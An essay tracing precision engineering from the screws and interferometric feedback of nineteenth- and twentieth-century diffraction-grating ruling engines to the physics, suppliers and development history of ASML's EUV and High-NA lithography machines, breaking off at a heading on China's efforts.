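If a grating has 15,000 grooves to the inch and each first-order ghost is 1/25,000 as bright as its line, the error e is the groove spacing d divided by 158π, since the square root of 1/25,000 is 1/158. That is 3.4 nanometres, about the width of a dozen atoms. In the sixth order, the same error makes the ghosts 36 times brighter relative to their lines, or about 1/700 as bright as the lines.

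The ghosts appear at wavelengths of λ(1 ± d/mp). With a screw pitch p of 2 millimetres, the green line at 546 nanometres has first-order ghosts 0.46 nanometres to either side. This is less than the gap between the two sodium lines, so an observer could easily mistake a ghost for a faint real line.

### Rowland's screw

In the 1870s the best gratings came from L. M. Rutherfurd, a New York lawyer who ruled them as a hobby. They were at most about two inches (5 centimetres) wide, with some 30,000 grooves, and only about one in four was good. Henry Rowland, professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, heard a colleague describe how hard it was to space the grooves evenly. According to Harrison, Rowland replied that it should not be very difficult, and the colleague challenged him to do it. About two years later, Rowland and his instrument maker, Schneider, had a working ruling engine.

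Rowland described how he made the screw in his Encyclopædia Britannica article on screws. A lathe could already cut a screw a foot long with errors no greater than a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres). For a finished screw 9 inches long, he cut a longer one from soft steel, with about 20 threads to the inch, and put it inside a brass or steel nut 11 inches long. The nut was in four segments so he could tighten it as the work went on. He ran the nut back and forth with emery and oil, under water held to within a degree, and turned it end for end every ten minutes for two weeks. Then he cut off the screw's imperfect ends.

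A long nut that fits tightly at one place on a screw will jam at another unless the thread is uniform. Abrasive inside the nut grinds away whatever makes it jam. The method combines the averaging of Maudslay's long nuts with the reversals described earlier.

In 1882 Rowland, in *Preliminary notice of the results accomplished in the manufacture and theory*, called his ruling engine's screw "practically perfect". He had found no error as large as a hundred-thousandth of an inch (250 nanometres), a hundredfold improvement on a lathe-cut screw. Grinding the screw in a nut with emery produced this accuracy without a more accurate screw to copy.

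Harrison disagreed that the screws were perfect, and blamed their "rather serious periodic errors" for the false lines that spectroscopists later named Rowland ghosts. Rowland blamed the mounting. In his engine, the graduated head that measured the screw's rotation was slightly off centre, which shifted the grooves periodically by 1/300,000 of an inch, or 85 nanometres. By the formula above, this would produce first-order ghosts about 1/44 as bright as the line, and Rowland wrote that the error would ruin any grating unless corrected. Builders at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California later traced such errors mainly to the bearing at the end of the screw, which suggests that Rowland was probably right.

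Rowland's gratings transformed spectroscopy. One of his first had nearly 160,000 grooves. By 1883 he had several gratings 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide with resolving powers above 150,000, against about 30,000 for the best sets of prisms. He also ruled gratings on concave mirrors, which focus the spectrum themselves and so need no lenses, whose glass absorbs ultraviolet light. When he showed them in London, the chemist James Dewar, who had spent three years mapping the ultraviolet spectrum, said that concave gratings would have made the work much easier, according to Scientific American's *Spectrum Gratings*. Rowland used his gratings to measure the wavelengths of lines in sunlight, and the astronomer George Ellery Hale used one to discover the magnetic fields of sunspots.

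Rowland published the method for making the screw but not the full design of the engine, which his friends described after he died in 1901. Nobert, a German who ruled small gratings before Rowland, never revealed his process. H. J. Grayson, an Australian nurseryman, improved the craft, but his widow burned his papers within hours of his death. Even Rowland's own engines were hard to keep running. A caretaker tried to make close-fitting nuts by heating the screws and casting soft metal around them, and the screws buckled. The engines did not work again until 1909, after John Anderson, another physicist at the university, obtained new screws.

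### Michelson's engine

Albert Michelson, who had measured the metre bar in wavelengths of light, wanted an engine that could rule gratings 14 inches (36 centimetres) wide. His daughter recalled that he expected to finish it in four or five months (Babcock 1986, *Diffraction gratings at the Mount Wilson Observatory*). Harrison dates the start of the work to 1900, but Michelson's own account implies about 1903. The engine ruled its best gratings between about 1906 and 1915, and even these were only a little over 9 inches wide.

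A grating of that width needs a longer screw than Rowland's, and the difficulty of making a screw grows much faster than its length. In 1912 Michelson said that smoothing his 20-inch screw had taken fifteen years. This does not fit either starting date, and Harrison thought Michelson was emphasising the size of the engine. Workers at the University of Chicago later found better methods and smoothed two screws for the same engine with about three months of one man's labour.

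Michelson made the screw's errors small, and above all constant, so that he could measure and correct them. He did not try to grind them all away, because long grinding rounds off the threads. To measure the errors, he attached one mirror of an interferometer to the carriage that held the grating. The lamps of the time gave clear interference fringes only over short distances, so he could not count fringes along the whole screw. Instead, he used a standard made of two mirrors a fixed distance apart, and moved the carriage forward by one length of the standard at a time. At each step he recorded how far the fringes were from where they should have been. He used a standard a tenth of a millimetre long to find the periodic errors, and one of 10 millimetres or more to find how the pitch changed along the screw. He could read a tenth of a fringe, which was about 25 nanometres.

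Two mechanical correctors then adjusted the motion, one by slightly changing the rotation of the wheel that turned the screw and the other by shifting the nut. Michelson also floated the heavy carriage on mercury to reduce friction and rested the rounded end of the screw against a flat diamond.

Michelson's best-documented grating had about 110,000 grooves across 9.4 inches. Its theoretical resolving power in the sixth order was 660,000, and he reported 600,000 from the photographic negative. Other builders disputed the record because no one could retest the gratings. Michelson had dropped one of the large ones. Harrison says this happened at a banquet celebrating Michelson's Nobel prize, but Babcock heard from one of Michelson's students that he dropped it on a concrete floor after first testing it. Another had warped because its blank was too thin. By Harrison's stricter standard, the record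 resolving power before 1950 was 400,000.

Periodic errors from the end bearing also drifted, so a cam cut to match an earlier error no longer corrected them accurately. Michelson reportedly said that he regretted having "got this bear by the tail". He wrote in 1915 that he had early on tried controlling the engine directly by light waves and was keeping the idea in reserve. The method needed a lamp whose waves stayed in step over a much greater distance than those of existing lamps, and no such lamp was available until about 1950.

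### Harrison's engine at MIT

George Harrison ran the spectroscopy laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had reportedly vowed never to build a ruling engine. In the late 1940s the University of Chicago gave MIT the larger of Michelson's two engines, and he began rebuilding it. The screw had sat in storage during the war, supported only at its ends, and had sagged by about a ten-thousandth of an inch. This alone produced a periodic error forty times what a grating could tolerate. MIT's *Techniques for Ruling Improved Large Diffraction Gratings*, Harrison's final report to NASA on the work of 1966 to 1971, attributes positioning errors in the assembled engine of some 600 times the tolerable size to warping and wear. If the tolerance was a millionth of an inch, the errors were about 15 micrometres, no better than those of an ordinary lathe.

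At Johns Hopkins, John Strong built an engine that outside disturbances would hardly affect. Its two screws faced in opposite directions, so when one expanded in the heat, the other cancelled the effect. Harrison's competing approach was to accept that his engine would be disturbed and arrange to correct it continuously.

His device, the commensurator, compared two electrical signals, one from the fringes of an interferometer, which tracked how far the carriage had moved, and one from a generator on the screw, which tracked how far it should have moved. If the two got out of step by as little as a fiftieth of a fringe, about 5 nanometres, a motor turned slightly to correct the difference. The interferometer's light came from a lamp containing a single isotope, mercury-198, which physicists made by bombarding gold with neutrons.

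Harrison used both the screw and the interference fringes, because the fringes sometimes disappeared. The screw was steady over short distances and times, while the fringes were accurate over long ones. He planned to remove 90 per cent of the repeatable error with a cam and correct the rest with the motor.

An error map, like Michelson's cams, can correct only errors that repeat. Feedback also corrects new errors, as long as the interferometer detects them and the motor responds in time. Accuracy is then limited by the interferometer rather than by the machine's repeatability.

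The gauge relied on the wavelength of light, which changes by about one part in a million when air pressure changes by 300 pascals, as it easily can with the weather. Over 25 centimetres, this moves a groove by 250 nanometres, ten times the tolerance, so Harrison's team added a device that corrected for pressure automatically. The balls under the carriage also made it twist slightly as it moved, which would have left the grooves out of parallel, so a second interferometer and motor held the rotation to within a hundredth of an arcsecond. Harrison also kept the carriage moving at a constant speed instead of stopping it for each groove, because friction varies whenever a machine stops and starts.

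By 1955 the engine was ruling gratings up to 10 inches (25 centimetres) wide, with better resolving power and weaker ghosts than any previously available. Two years later, after 70 test gratings, its best 8-inch-wide rulings had resolving powers of about 600,000 in green light. At a steep angle of 74 degrees, the ghosts were between 1/700 and 1/800 as bright as the spectral line. In the first order of a grating with 15,000 grooves to the inch, the equivalent ghosts would be between 1/25,000 and 1/29,000 as bright as the line, which implies a periodic error of little more than 3 nanometres. The electronics had run for thousands of hours without failing. The gratings still scattered more light than users wanted, and some spectral lines had faint satellites close beside them.

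### Ruling engines made from measuring machines

In 1961 Harrison's group started again with a commercial machine, a No. 3 measuring machine from Moore Special Tool, which also made the M5Z that the Bureau of Standards later used for its work on error maps. They added a carriage for the diamond and used interferometers to control the table's position and rotation. They also replaced the mercury lamp with a laser, which extended the control beyond 10 inches. The resulting B engine ruled areas up to 8 by 16 inches (20 by 41 centimetres).

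The B engine ruled many echelles, coarse gratings with steep-sided grooves that work at high angles and in high orders. A typical one had 316 grooves per millimetre, a spacing of exactly ten fringes of the laser's red light. Used at 79 degrees, a grating 41 centimetres wide has a theoretical resolving power of about 1.5 million in green light. According to MIT, the new engine reduced ghosts, satellites and scattered light by orders of magnitude.

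The group's C engine, based on a larger Moore machine, began test rulings at the end of 1967 and by 1969 was making good gratings up to 12 by 15 inches. But the team tried six times to rule a 12-inch grating for the Mount Wilson Observatory and failed for a different reason each time. The grating needed 135,000 feet (41 kilometres) of groove, which would take about eight days to rule at the engine's top speed of 12 strokes a minute. A single fault in that time could ruin it. The diamond also wore down during ruling, which changed the shape of the grooves.

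The team found two main causes for the uneven spacing. The control laser warmed the air around it, so they cooled the laser separately. The fused silica bar that guided the diamond was too slender for such long strokes, so they ordered a thicker one. The interferometers measured the position of the blank but not that of the diamond, so feedback could not correct errors in the diamond's position, and the guide bar still had to be mechanically excellent.

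MIT hoped to rule echelles of 16 by 24 inches by the middle of 1972. The C engine has since ruled gratings of roughly that size, after it moved to an astronomical association in Tucson and later to a commercial grating maker, and received two new control systems. The B engine also improved. Loewen, Wiley and Portas (1987), in *Large Diffraction Grating Ruling Engine With Nanometer Digital Control System*, report that digital control in steps of 0.09 nanometres left no detectable ghosts, which implies a periodic error below 0.5 nanometres.

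### How far feedback replaced mechanical perfection

Harrison's stated policy was to make the mechanics only as good as he readily could and correct the remaining errors with optics and electronics. On his first engine, this approach reduced the error by a factor of about 600 in roughly seven years. That is much more than the hundredfold reduction estimated earlier for a good gauge and a correcting cam, because feedback could also correct errors that did not repeat.

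Ruling engines could still be improved by mechanical means alone. Mount Wilson's first engine had proved too large for its frame, so in 1929 the observatory started a smaller and stiffer one, also named B. Workers heated and cooled its base for two years to relieve stresses in the iron, and the toolmaker Elmer Prall cut and smoothed a screw that showed no error in later tests. In 1956 a grating 20 centimetres wide from this engine reached a resolving power of 676,000 out of a theoretical 679,000. The observatory did not add interferometer control until 1959.

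| Engine | Date of result | Ruled width | Resolving power | How the builders kept the spacing even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland's | 1883 | 15 cm | Over 150,000 | Ground screw |
| Michelson's | By 1915 | 24 cm | 600,000 (disputed) | Screw with mechanical correctors |
| Mount Wilson B | 1956 | 20 cm | 676,000 | Exceptional screw and bearings |
| MIT A | 1957 | 20 cm | About 600,000 | Feedback with a mercury lamp |
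| MIT B | By 1970 | 41 cm | Up to 1.5 million in theory | Feedback with a laser |

At a width of 20 centimetres, the two approaches were about equally good. But feedback did not depend on someone like Prall, whose screw Babcock thought was probably unique, and it could be extended to larger gratings. Even at Mount Wilson, the periodic error was hard to keep low without feedback.

Michelson had the idea of using feedback by 1915, but Harrison needed the mercury lamp, light detectors and fast electronics, all invented outside the craft, to make it work. Gratings had contributed to this progress, since physicists used spectra measured with gratings to develop quantum theory, on which the laser depends. The longest chain of tools behind the B engine therefore probably runs through light sources and electronics, with the earlier ruling engines playing only a small part.

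Developing a ruling engine still took years once the parts existed. The clearest example is the B engine, which took from 1961 to 1970 even though the group already had a proven method, a team that had used it and an excellent machine to build on. This was partly because builders have to rule a grating and test it to learn whether an engine works, which takes days for a large grating. The group was also small. MIT's list of everyone who worked on the project between 1966 and 1971 has fifteen names, including two students and two secretaries. A larger team with several engines could surely have run more tests at once, but nobody tried this, so we don't know how much time it would have saved.

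Designers can sometimes work around the limits of existing ruling engines. The 200-inch (5-metre) Hale Telescope in California began observing in 1949, but its largest spectrograph could not, because it needed a 30 by 40 centimetre grating that nobody could rule. Ira Bowen, a former student of Michelson's, proposed mounting four smaller gratings side by side and adjusting them until their spectra overlapped. The B engine at Mount Wilson ruled all four, which went into the spectrograph in 1950 and served for 33 years. Together they collected as much light as one large grating, but they had only the resolving power of a single small one, which was enough for this spectrograph.

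### Gratings made without a diamond

In his 1915 paper, Michelson also suggested making a grating without a ruling engine. Light waves reflected straight back on themselves form a fixed pattern of bright and dark layers, and a tilted photographic plate would record these as parallel lines. He expected a resolving power of more than a million. The method became practical in the late 1960s, once lasers could supply waves that stayed in step over a large area.

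To make one of these holographic gratings, opticians coat a blank with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and cross two laser beams on its surface to form bright and dark stripes. If the beams arrive from opposite sides of the perpendicular, each at an angle θ to it, the bright stripes are λ/(2 sin θ) apart, where λ is the wavelength. With blue light of 488 nanometres, an angle of about 8.3 degrees gives the 1.69-micrometre spacing of a grating with 15,000 grooves to the inch. A developer then removes part of the resist, leaving the grooves.

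All the grooves of a holographic grating form at the same time, so they aren't affected by a screw's repeating errors or by changes in the weather over a week of ruling. Newport writes that a properly made holographic grating has no measurable ghosts. Its accuracy depends on the lenses and mirrors that shape the beams. A scratch on a lens can print a bull's-eye pattern on the master grating, and the pattern then appears in every copy. Roughness in the resist still scatters light.

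Manufacturers can also use lithography, printing the grooves through a mask or drawing them in resist with an electron beam, then etching them into the surface. An electron beam does not wear out like a diamond, but it can draw only a small area at a time, so a stage has to move the blank between areas. A laser interferometer usually controls the stage, and its builders face much the same positioning problem as Harrison did.

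Ruling is still used alongside these methods, partly because a diamond is good at shaping the coarse, steep grooves of an echelle. Many copies can be moulded from one master, so a few engines can supply a large market. MKS runs four engines, including MIT's B and C and Michelson's second engine. Michelson began that engine in 1910, and it has had digital control with a laser interferometer since 1990.

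## Lithography machines and the chain of suppliers behind them

A lithography machine projects a whole pattern of fine lines at once, whereas a ruling engine cuts one groove at a time and may need more than a week for a large grating. The latest lithography machines print more than a hundred silicon discs an hour. They depend on accurate motion, interferometers and stable glass, and are probably the most demanding product that industry now makes in quantity.

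### How light prints a circuit

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a silicon disc, or wafer. To make a layer, chipmakers coat the wafer with the material they want to shape, then with light-sensitive photoresist. The lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size, and optics shrink the image onto the resist. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, reactive gases etch the uncovered material, and the chipmaker strips off the remaining resist. Turning a wafer into chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

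The image covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine sweeps the mask through a narrow strip of light while the wafer moves in step at a quarter of the speed. The wafer then shifts to the next rectangle. Every layer has to line up with the one below, so the machine must return to the same place on the wafer dozens of times over several months.

### The finest line a machine can print

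The narrowest line depends on the wavelength λ and the numerical aperture NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer:

narrowest line = k₁ × λ / NA

The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the direction of the lighting, and it has a lower limit. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits light into beams, as a grating does. A single beam would light the wafer evenly, so at least two have to cross to form stripes. As with holographic gratings, two beams arriving from opposite sides, each at an angle θ from the perpendicular, make stripes λ/(2 sin θ) apart. In air or vacuum, the largest angle the optics can deliver has a sine equal to NA, so the stripes can be no closer than λ/(2NA). Each line is half as wide as that spacing, so k₁ can't go below 0.25. Factories get down to about 0.3 on their hardest layers.

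| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), with water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

The best deep-ultraviolet machines keep a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, which allows the machines' numerical aperture to exceed 1.

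Chipmakers can print finer patterns than the formula allows by splitting a layer between several masks and exposing the wafer through each in turn, but this is slow. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a "7-nanometre" chip (a trade name, not a measurement) takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

A larger NA also makes the image harder to keep in focus. The depth of focus, the range over which the image stays sharp, is k₂λ/NA², where k₂ is another empirical factor. Raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 narrows the lines by 40 per cent but reduces the depth of focus by a factor of 2.8. If k₂ is 0.5, the depth falls from 62 to 22 nanometres, and the machine has to hold the wafer's surface within that range.

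### Inside an EUV machine

No known material is transparent at 13.5 nanometres, and even air absorbs the light. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

The light comes from droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide. A generator fires 50,000 of them a second across a vacuum vessel, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse spreads the droplet out, and the second turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). The process uses about 18 grams of tin an hour, and hydrogen gas keeps most of it from settling on the nearest mirror.

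The source has to be bright partly because a given dose of EUV light contains few photons. Each carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons land on a square 10 nanometres wide. That number varies randomly by about 45 (√2,000), or 2 per cent, and chipmakers need a larger dose to reduce that percentage.

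A bare surface reflects almost none of this light, so each mirror is coated with about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair half a wavelength thick. Light reflected from one pair travels a full wavelength further than light from the pair above, so the faint reflections reinforce one another and together return about 70 per cent of the light. A dozen such reflections leave only 1.4 per cent, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by SPIE, the international optics society. Raising the reflectance of every mirror from 70 to 71 per cent would deliver nearly a fifth more light.

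The mask is a mirror too, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing film on top. It is always in focus, so a flaw in it appears on every chip. *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000), a detailed description of the American prototype, reports that the coating process added 0.011 defects per square centimetre. That is an average of 1.5 defects on a mask of 135 square centimetres. If defects fall at random, fewer than one mask in four would have none. The target was 0.003 per square centimetre, which would leave about two in three masks free of defects. In Sandia's *Decades of innovation*, a team leader at the US national laboratory that assembled the prototype compares the limit on dust to allowing nothing bigger than a basketball anywhere in the continental United States.

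Magnets hold up the stage that carries the wafer, because ordinary bearings would shed particles. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes the newest stage as accurate to less than a nanometre, with its position checked and adjusted 20,000 times a second. At half a metre per second, a stage travels 25 micrometres between checks, so the controller has to predict its position as well as correct it. Harrison used the same kind of feedback on his ruling engine. The prototype's stages used interferometers. On ASML's later DUV machines, sensors read the position from finely ruled gratings so that the light crosses only a short stretch of air.

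### How accurate the mirrors must be

A mirror focuses light sharply only if the waves from every part of it arrive in step. A common rule, Maréchal's criterion, allows an average error of a fourteenth of a wavelength in the combined wave. At that limit, the focused spot has about 82 per cent of its ideal peak brightness (e^−(2π/14)²).

For EUV light, the allowance is 13.5/14, or 0.96 nanometres. The projection optics have six mirrors. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and each mirror may contribute 0.96/√6, or 0.39 nanometres. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, which halves the allowance again:

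surface error = λ / (14 × 2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nm

That is about the width of a silicon atom. A surface can be this accurate because the figure is an average over patches containing millions of atoms. For the prototype's four mirrors, the same calculation gives 0.24 nanometres, and its builders aimed for 0.25. Hubble's polishers were working to the wrong shape, but they matched it to about 10 nanometres, an error roughly 50 times larger.

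DUV lenses can tolerate much larger surface errors than EUV mirrors. The wavelength is 14 times longer, and a bump on a glass lens changes the optical path by about half the bump's height, while a bump on a mirror changes it by twice the height. With the same number of surfaces, the errors on each lens surface could be about 50 times as large.

The mirrors also have to be smooth at finer scales, because roughness scatters light into areas that should stay dark. For a given roughness, the scattered share is proportional to 1/λ², so it is about 200 times larger at 13.5 nanometres than at 193. The coating can also spoil a good surface. Forty pairs of layers are about 270 nanometres thick, and if that thickness varies by one part in a thousand across the mirror, the variation alone exceeds the whole allowance.

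### Measuring the mirrors with a pinhole

An ordinary interferometer compares a mirror with a polished reference surface. Any fault in the reference ends up in the mirror, much as the error from a misplaced lens ended up in Hubble's. To measure a mirror to within a fraction of an atom's width, opticians needed a more accurate reference than anyone could polish.

Makers of EUV mirrors used a pinhole to produce the reference wave for measuring them. Light that passes through a pinhole spreads out as a nearly perfect spherical wave, even if the incoming beam is quite distorted, because the beam hardly varies across such a tiny opening. In one arrangement, part of the spherical wave goes straight to a camera. The rest travels to the mirror and back before it reaches the camera, where the two parts interfere. The fringes show how far the mirror departs from a sphere. Most EUV mirrors are not meant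 to be spherical, so a computer subtracts the intended departure to find the error.

Diefendorff reports that the interferometer used to make the prototype's mirrors was accurate to a three-hundredth of a wavelength, or 0.044 nanometres, and calls it the key to making them. Unlike earlier instruments, which gave only relative errors, it measured the mirrors' absolute shape. Its reference was the spherical wave produced when light diffracts through a tiny round hole, which is far easier to make than a perfect sphere of glass.

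The laboratories also tested finished optics with EUV light, which reveals coating faults that visible light would not. For the prototype's aperture of 0.1, this test needs pinholes no wider than about 100 nanometres. People make holes that small with electron beams and etching, both techniques from chipmaking.

"Everything you can measure, you can manufacture," says Erik Loopstra, a leader of the optics work at ASML and its German partner Zeiss, in SPIE's profile. This seems nearly right for mirrors, since an ion beam can remove a few atoms' depth from any spot measured as high. It was much less true of the light source, because engineers could easily measure its low power but took many years to increase it.

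### Physics, from 1984 to 2001

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began thinking about printing chips with such short wavelengths in 1984. Two Americans, Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee, had just shown that multilayer mirrors could reflect them. Kinoshita used the mirrors to form the first images and presented them in 1986. By his own account, the audience was highly sceptical. The same year, Bell Laboratories asked the US government to fund similar work. According to VerWey, the reviewers replied that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

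Kinoshita carried on with about five colleagues. In the United States, the work moved to national laboratories with experience in laser fusion and X-ray optics. When the Department of Energy stopped paying for it, Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, in 1997 and put $250 million into three of the laboratories. Most of the industry still expected another technology to succeed. At one early industry meeting, EUV came last in a vote on the options, but two years later it came first.

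The prototype was complete in 2001. It stood 10 feet (3 metres) tall and could print lines of about 100 nanometres, but its light source was unsuited to commercial production. The first design, from 1991, fired a laser at solid gold, which sprayed debris over the mirrors. In 1994 the researchers switched to a jet of xenon gas and cut the debris by a factor of 100,000. But xenon shines most strongly near 11 nanometres, where these mirrors reflect poorly. A 1,700-watt laser produced about 10 watts of usable light, and only 1 watt reached the mask. Diefendorff gives a predicted speed of ten wafers an hour, but chipmakers wanted 80.

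Tin gives much more light at the right wavelength, but, like gold, it is a metal that coats the mirrors. The researchers initially rated tin last of six possible sources, but after several rounds of results it ranked first.

Entire lithography technologies also failed. IBM and NTT gave up on printing with X-rays through a mask held close to the wafer because they could not make good enough masks. Nikon worked on projecting patterns with electrons until 2005 but never made the process fast enough. Much of the industry planned to use 157-nanometre light, then dropped it when putting water between the lens and the wafer allowed 193-nanometre light to print finer features.

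### Suppliers, from 1997 to 2010

ASML started an EUV programme in 1997 and the next year formed a European consortium with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a maker of light sources. In 1999 it joined the American consortium, EUV LLC. Nikon and Canon, then the leading makers of lithography machines, could not join because the US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese firms. EUV LLC's former head later said this had prevented real competition.

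In 2001 ASML assigned a small team to build its own prototype. The physics had worked in a laboratory, but the team needed companies that could supply each part repeatedly and to specification. Everyone had expected the optics to be the hardest part, but Hofman writes that Zeiss solved them early enough to remove them from the list of critical problems. The vacuum caused more trouble than expected because many ordinary materials give off gases that contaminate the mirrors.

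The team shipped two demonstration machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The New York centre made the first full-sized test chips in 2008, and Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010. In 2000 the American laboratories had expected production machines by late 2005 at about $15 million each. Samsung's machine came five years later and cost $120 million. Canon had given up by then, and Nikon gave up in 2011 because of the expense.

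Some of this delay came from weak demand. Water-immersion DUV machines kept improving, so chipmakers could wait. Research budgets also shrank after the dot-com crash of 2001.

### Reliability, from 2010 to 2019

The Samsung machine worked, but it was far too slow. For several years the tin sources produced only a few watts. In 2013 Cymer, the Californian company that developed them, passed 10 watts by hitting each droplet with a weaker pulse first. ASML bought Cymer that year, and its engineers eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour.

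The parts also had to last. In 2000 the prototype's first mirror lost a tenth of its reflectance after about a billion pulses. A production source fires 50,000 times a second, so a mirror has to withstand 1.6 trillion pulses to last a year. Engineers can speed up some wear tests, but they more or less have to run a part for a year to be sure it will last that long.

Chipmakers had to develop masks, resists and design software to match, and each change affected the others. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's programme, says chipmakers took one or two generations of chips to learn to use the machines fully. Samsung sold the first phones with EUV-printed chips in 2019, though Benschop had once predicted volume production for 2006.

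Those phones came 33 years after Kinoshita's talk. The physics took about fifteen years, the work with suppliers about thirteen and reliability about nine, with the first two stages overlapping by about four. The physics could surely have gone faster, because for much of that time only a handful of people worked on an idea that most experts dismissed. It is harder to say the same of reliability. By 2012 ASML had a working design and its three largest customers had committed $6 billion in exchange for shares and further development, but commercial chips still took seven more years.

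### The supply chain today

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, including 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts, and weighs about 180 tonnes. ASML reports 5,100 suppliers in all and buys in about 80 per cent of its materials by value. VerWey puts the share of an EUV machine that ASML makes itself at 15 per cent. He lists the known suppliers, some of which sell to chipmakers rather than to ASML:

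| Part or material | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Laser | TRUMPF (Germany) |
| Tin light source | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML) |
| Source vessel, wafer handling | VDL (Netherlands) |
| Blank masks | AGC, Hoya (Japan) |
| Mask writing | IMS (Austria), NuFlare, JEOL (Japan) |
| Mask inspection | KLA (United States), Lasertec (Japan) |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan), and others |

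Several of these firms have few rivals or none. ASML says Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and that the company would effectively have to stop business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long time. The optics for one of the newest machines contain about 65,000 parts and take a year to make. When ASML set out in 2022 to raise its output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, its factory head said the main difficulty was with suppliers.

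No one person understands the whole of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. He thinks it would be extremely difficult for anyone to reproduce an EUV machine in a few years, which China is now trying to do.

Demand for lithography machines keeps rising. ASML (2026) reports selling 67 new machines of all kinds in the first quarter of the year and 86 in the second. Shilov (2026) wrote in October, in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, that customers were eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 because they expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

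### The newest machines

The High-NA machines cost about $380 million each and arrive in about 250 crates. They use light, mirrors and vacuum on the same principles as earlier machines, but redesigning the optics took more than eight years. In 2022 ASML expected factories to use the machines for volume production in 2025. Volume production began in July 2026, when ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was printing some layers of a laptop processor with them and shipping the chips to customers.

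By September, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers and three more were on their way, according to Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026). IT之家's Chinese-language report *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) adds that the machines had exposed 1.35 million wafers and were available 84 per cent of the time. ASML hopes to raise availability to 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent later.

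To accommodate the wider cone of light, the designers had to shrink the image more in one direction than in the other, which halves the area of each exposure. A chip larger than 26 by 16.5 millimetres therefore needs two exposures that join exactly. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, cites an IBM estimate that a High-NA exposure costs two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV one, so it saves money only where it replaces three or more ordinary exposures. According to one analysis, most layers will reach that point around 2030. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has bought machines for testing but has not committed to using them in production before 2029. Larger masks would avoid the joins, and TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports an expected productivity gain of 40 per cent.

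Light sources are also still improving. ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in 2025, four times the power that made EUV practical.

### Chips that print chips

An EUV machine cannot run without chips. Processors control the stages, time the laser pulses and compare each printed layer with the last. ASML says its machines could not print advanced chips without its control software. Chipmakers also use large computers to predict how diffraction will distort a pattern, and alter the mask to compensate.

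A lithography machine can be built with chips made by earlier machines because it does not need chips as fine as those it prints. Products with EUV-printed chips first went on sale in 2019, so ASML must have built its earlier EUV machines with chips from DUV or older machines. The American EUV prototype used processors from around 2000 to control its stages, when standard production machines used 248-nanometre light.

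The chain goes back through steadily coarser machines. When ASML started in 1984, its customers used light from mercury lamps at a wavelength of 436 nanometres. They later moved to lamps at 365 nanometres, then to lasers at 248 and 193. The first chipmakers, around 1960, could work without chips because they could draw a circuit by hand at a large scale and shrink it with a camera.

People starting without any chips would probably not have to repeat every step. A controller that corrects a stage 20,000 times a second has 50 microseconds for each correction. In that time, a 500-megahertz processor, typical of 2000, completes 25,000 clock cycles, which seems enough to control the stage's six motions. The process could take three manufacturing generations: lamps that print simple chips, a DUV machine controlled by those chips, and an EUV machine controlled by chips from the DUV machine. Nobody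 has tried this. The lasers, mirrors and vacuum equipment have their own supply chains, and slower computers would make masks much harder to design.

With today's industry in place, developers of a new lithography machine can buy the chips they need, and the machine takes one more generation of development. High-NA EUV, one such generation, made lines 1.7 times finer, while the earlier step from water-immersion DUV to the first EUV machines made them 3.5 times finer.

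Older machines still print most of the layers in any chip and nearly all the chips in ordinary products. Almost all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use. About ten years ago ASML had to start a programme to keep them running, because suppliers no longer made some of the electronics and the engineers who understood the machines were retiring. The work includes recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering the company's own designs.

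## Late starters who already know the answer

A country that copies an existing machine knows from the start that it works, and roughly how. The country's progress is the closest thing to a test of how much this knowledge speeds up development. The best current case is China, which is trying to build its own lithography machines because it can't buy ASML's best ones. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and Dutch export rules also cover its more advanced DUV machines.

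Knowledge alone would not explain a quick Chinese success, since the country has also hired experienced engineers, bought old machines to take apart and spent heavily. Slow progress would be easier to interpret, because it would mean that all these advantages together could not replace years of work.

### An EUV prototype in Shenzhen

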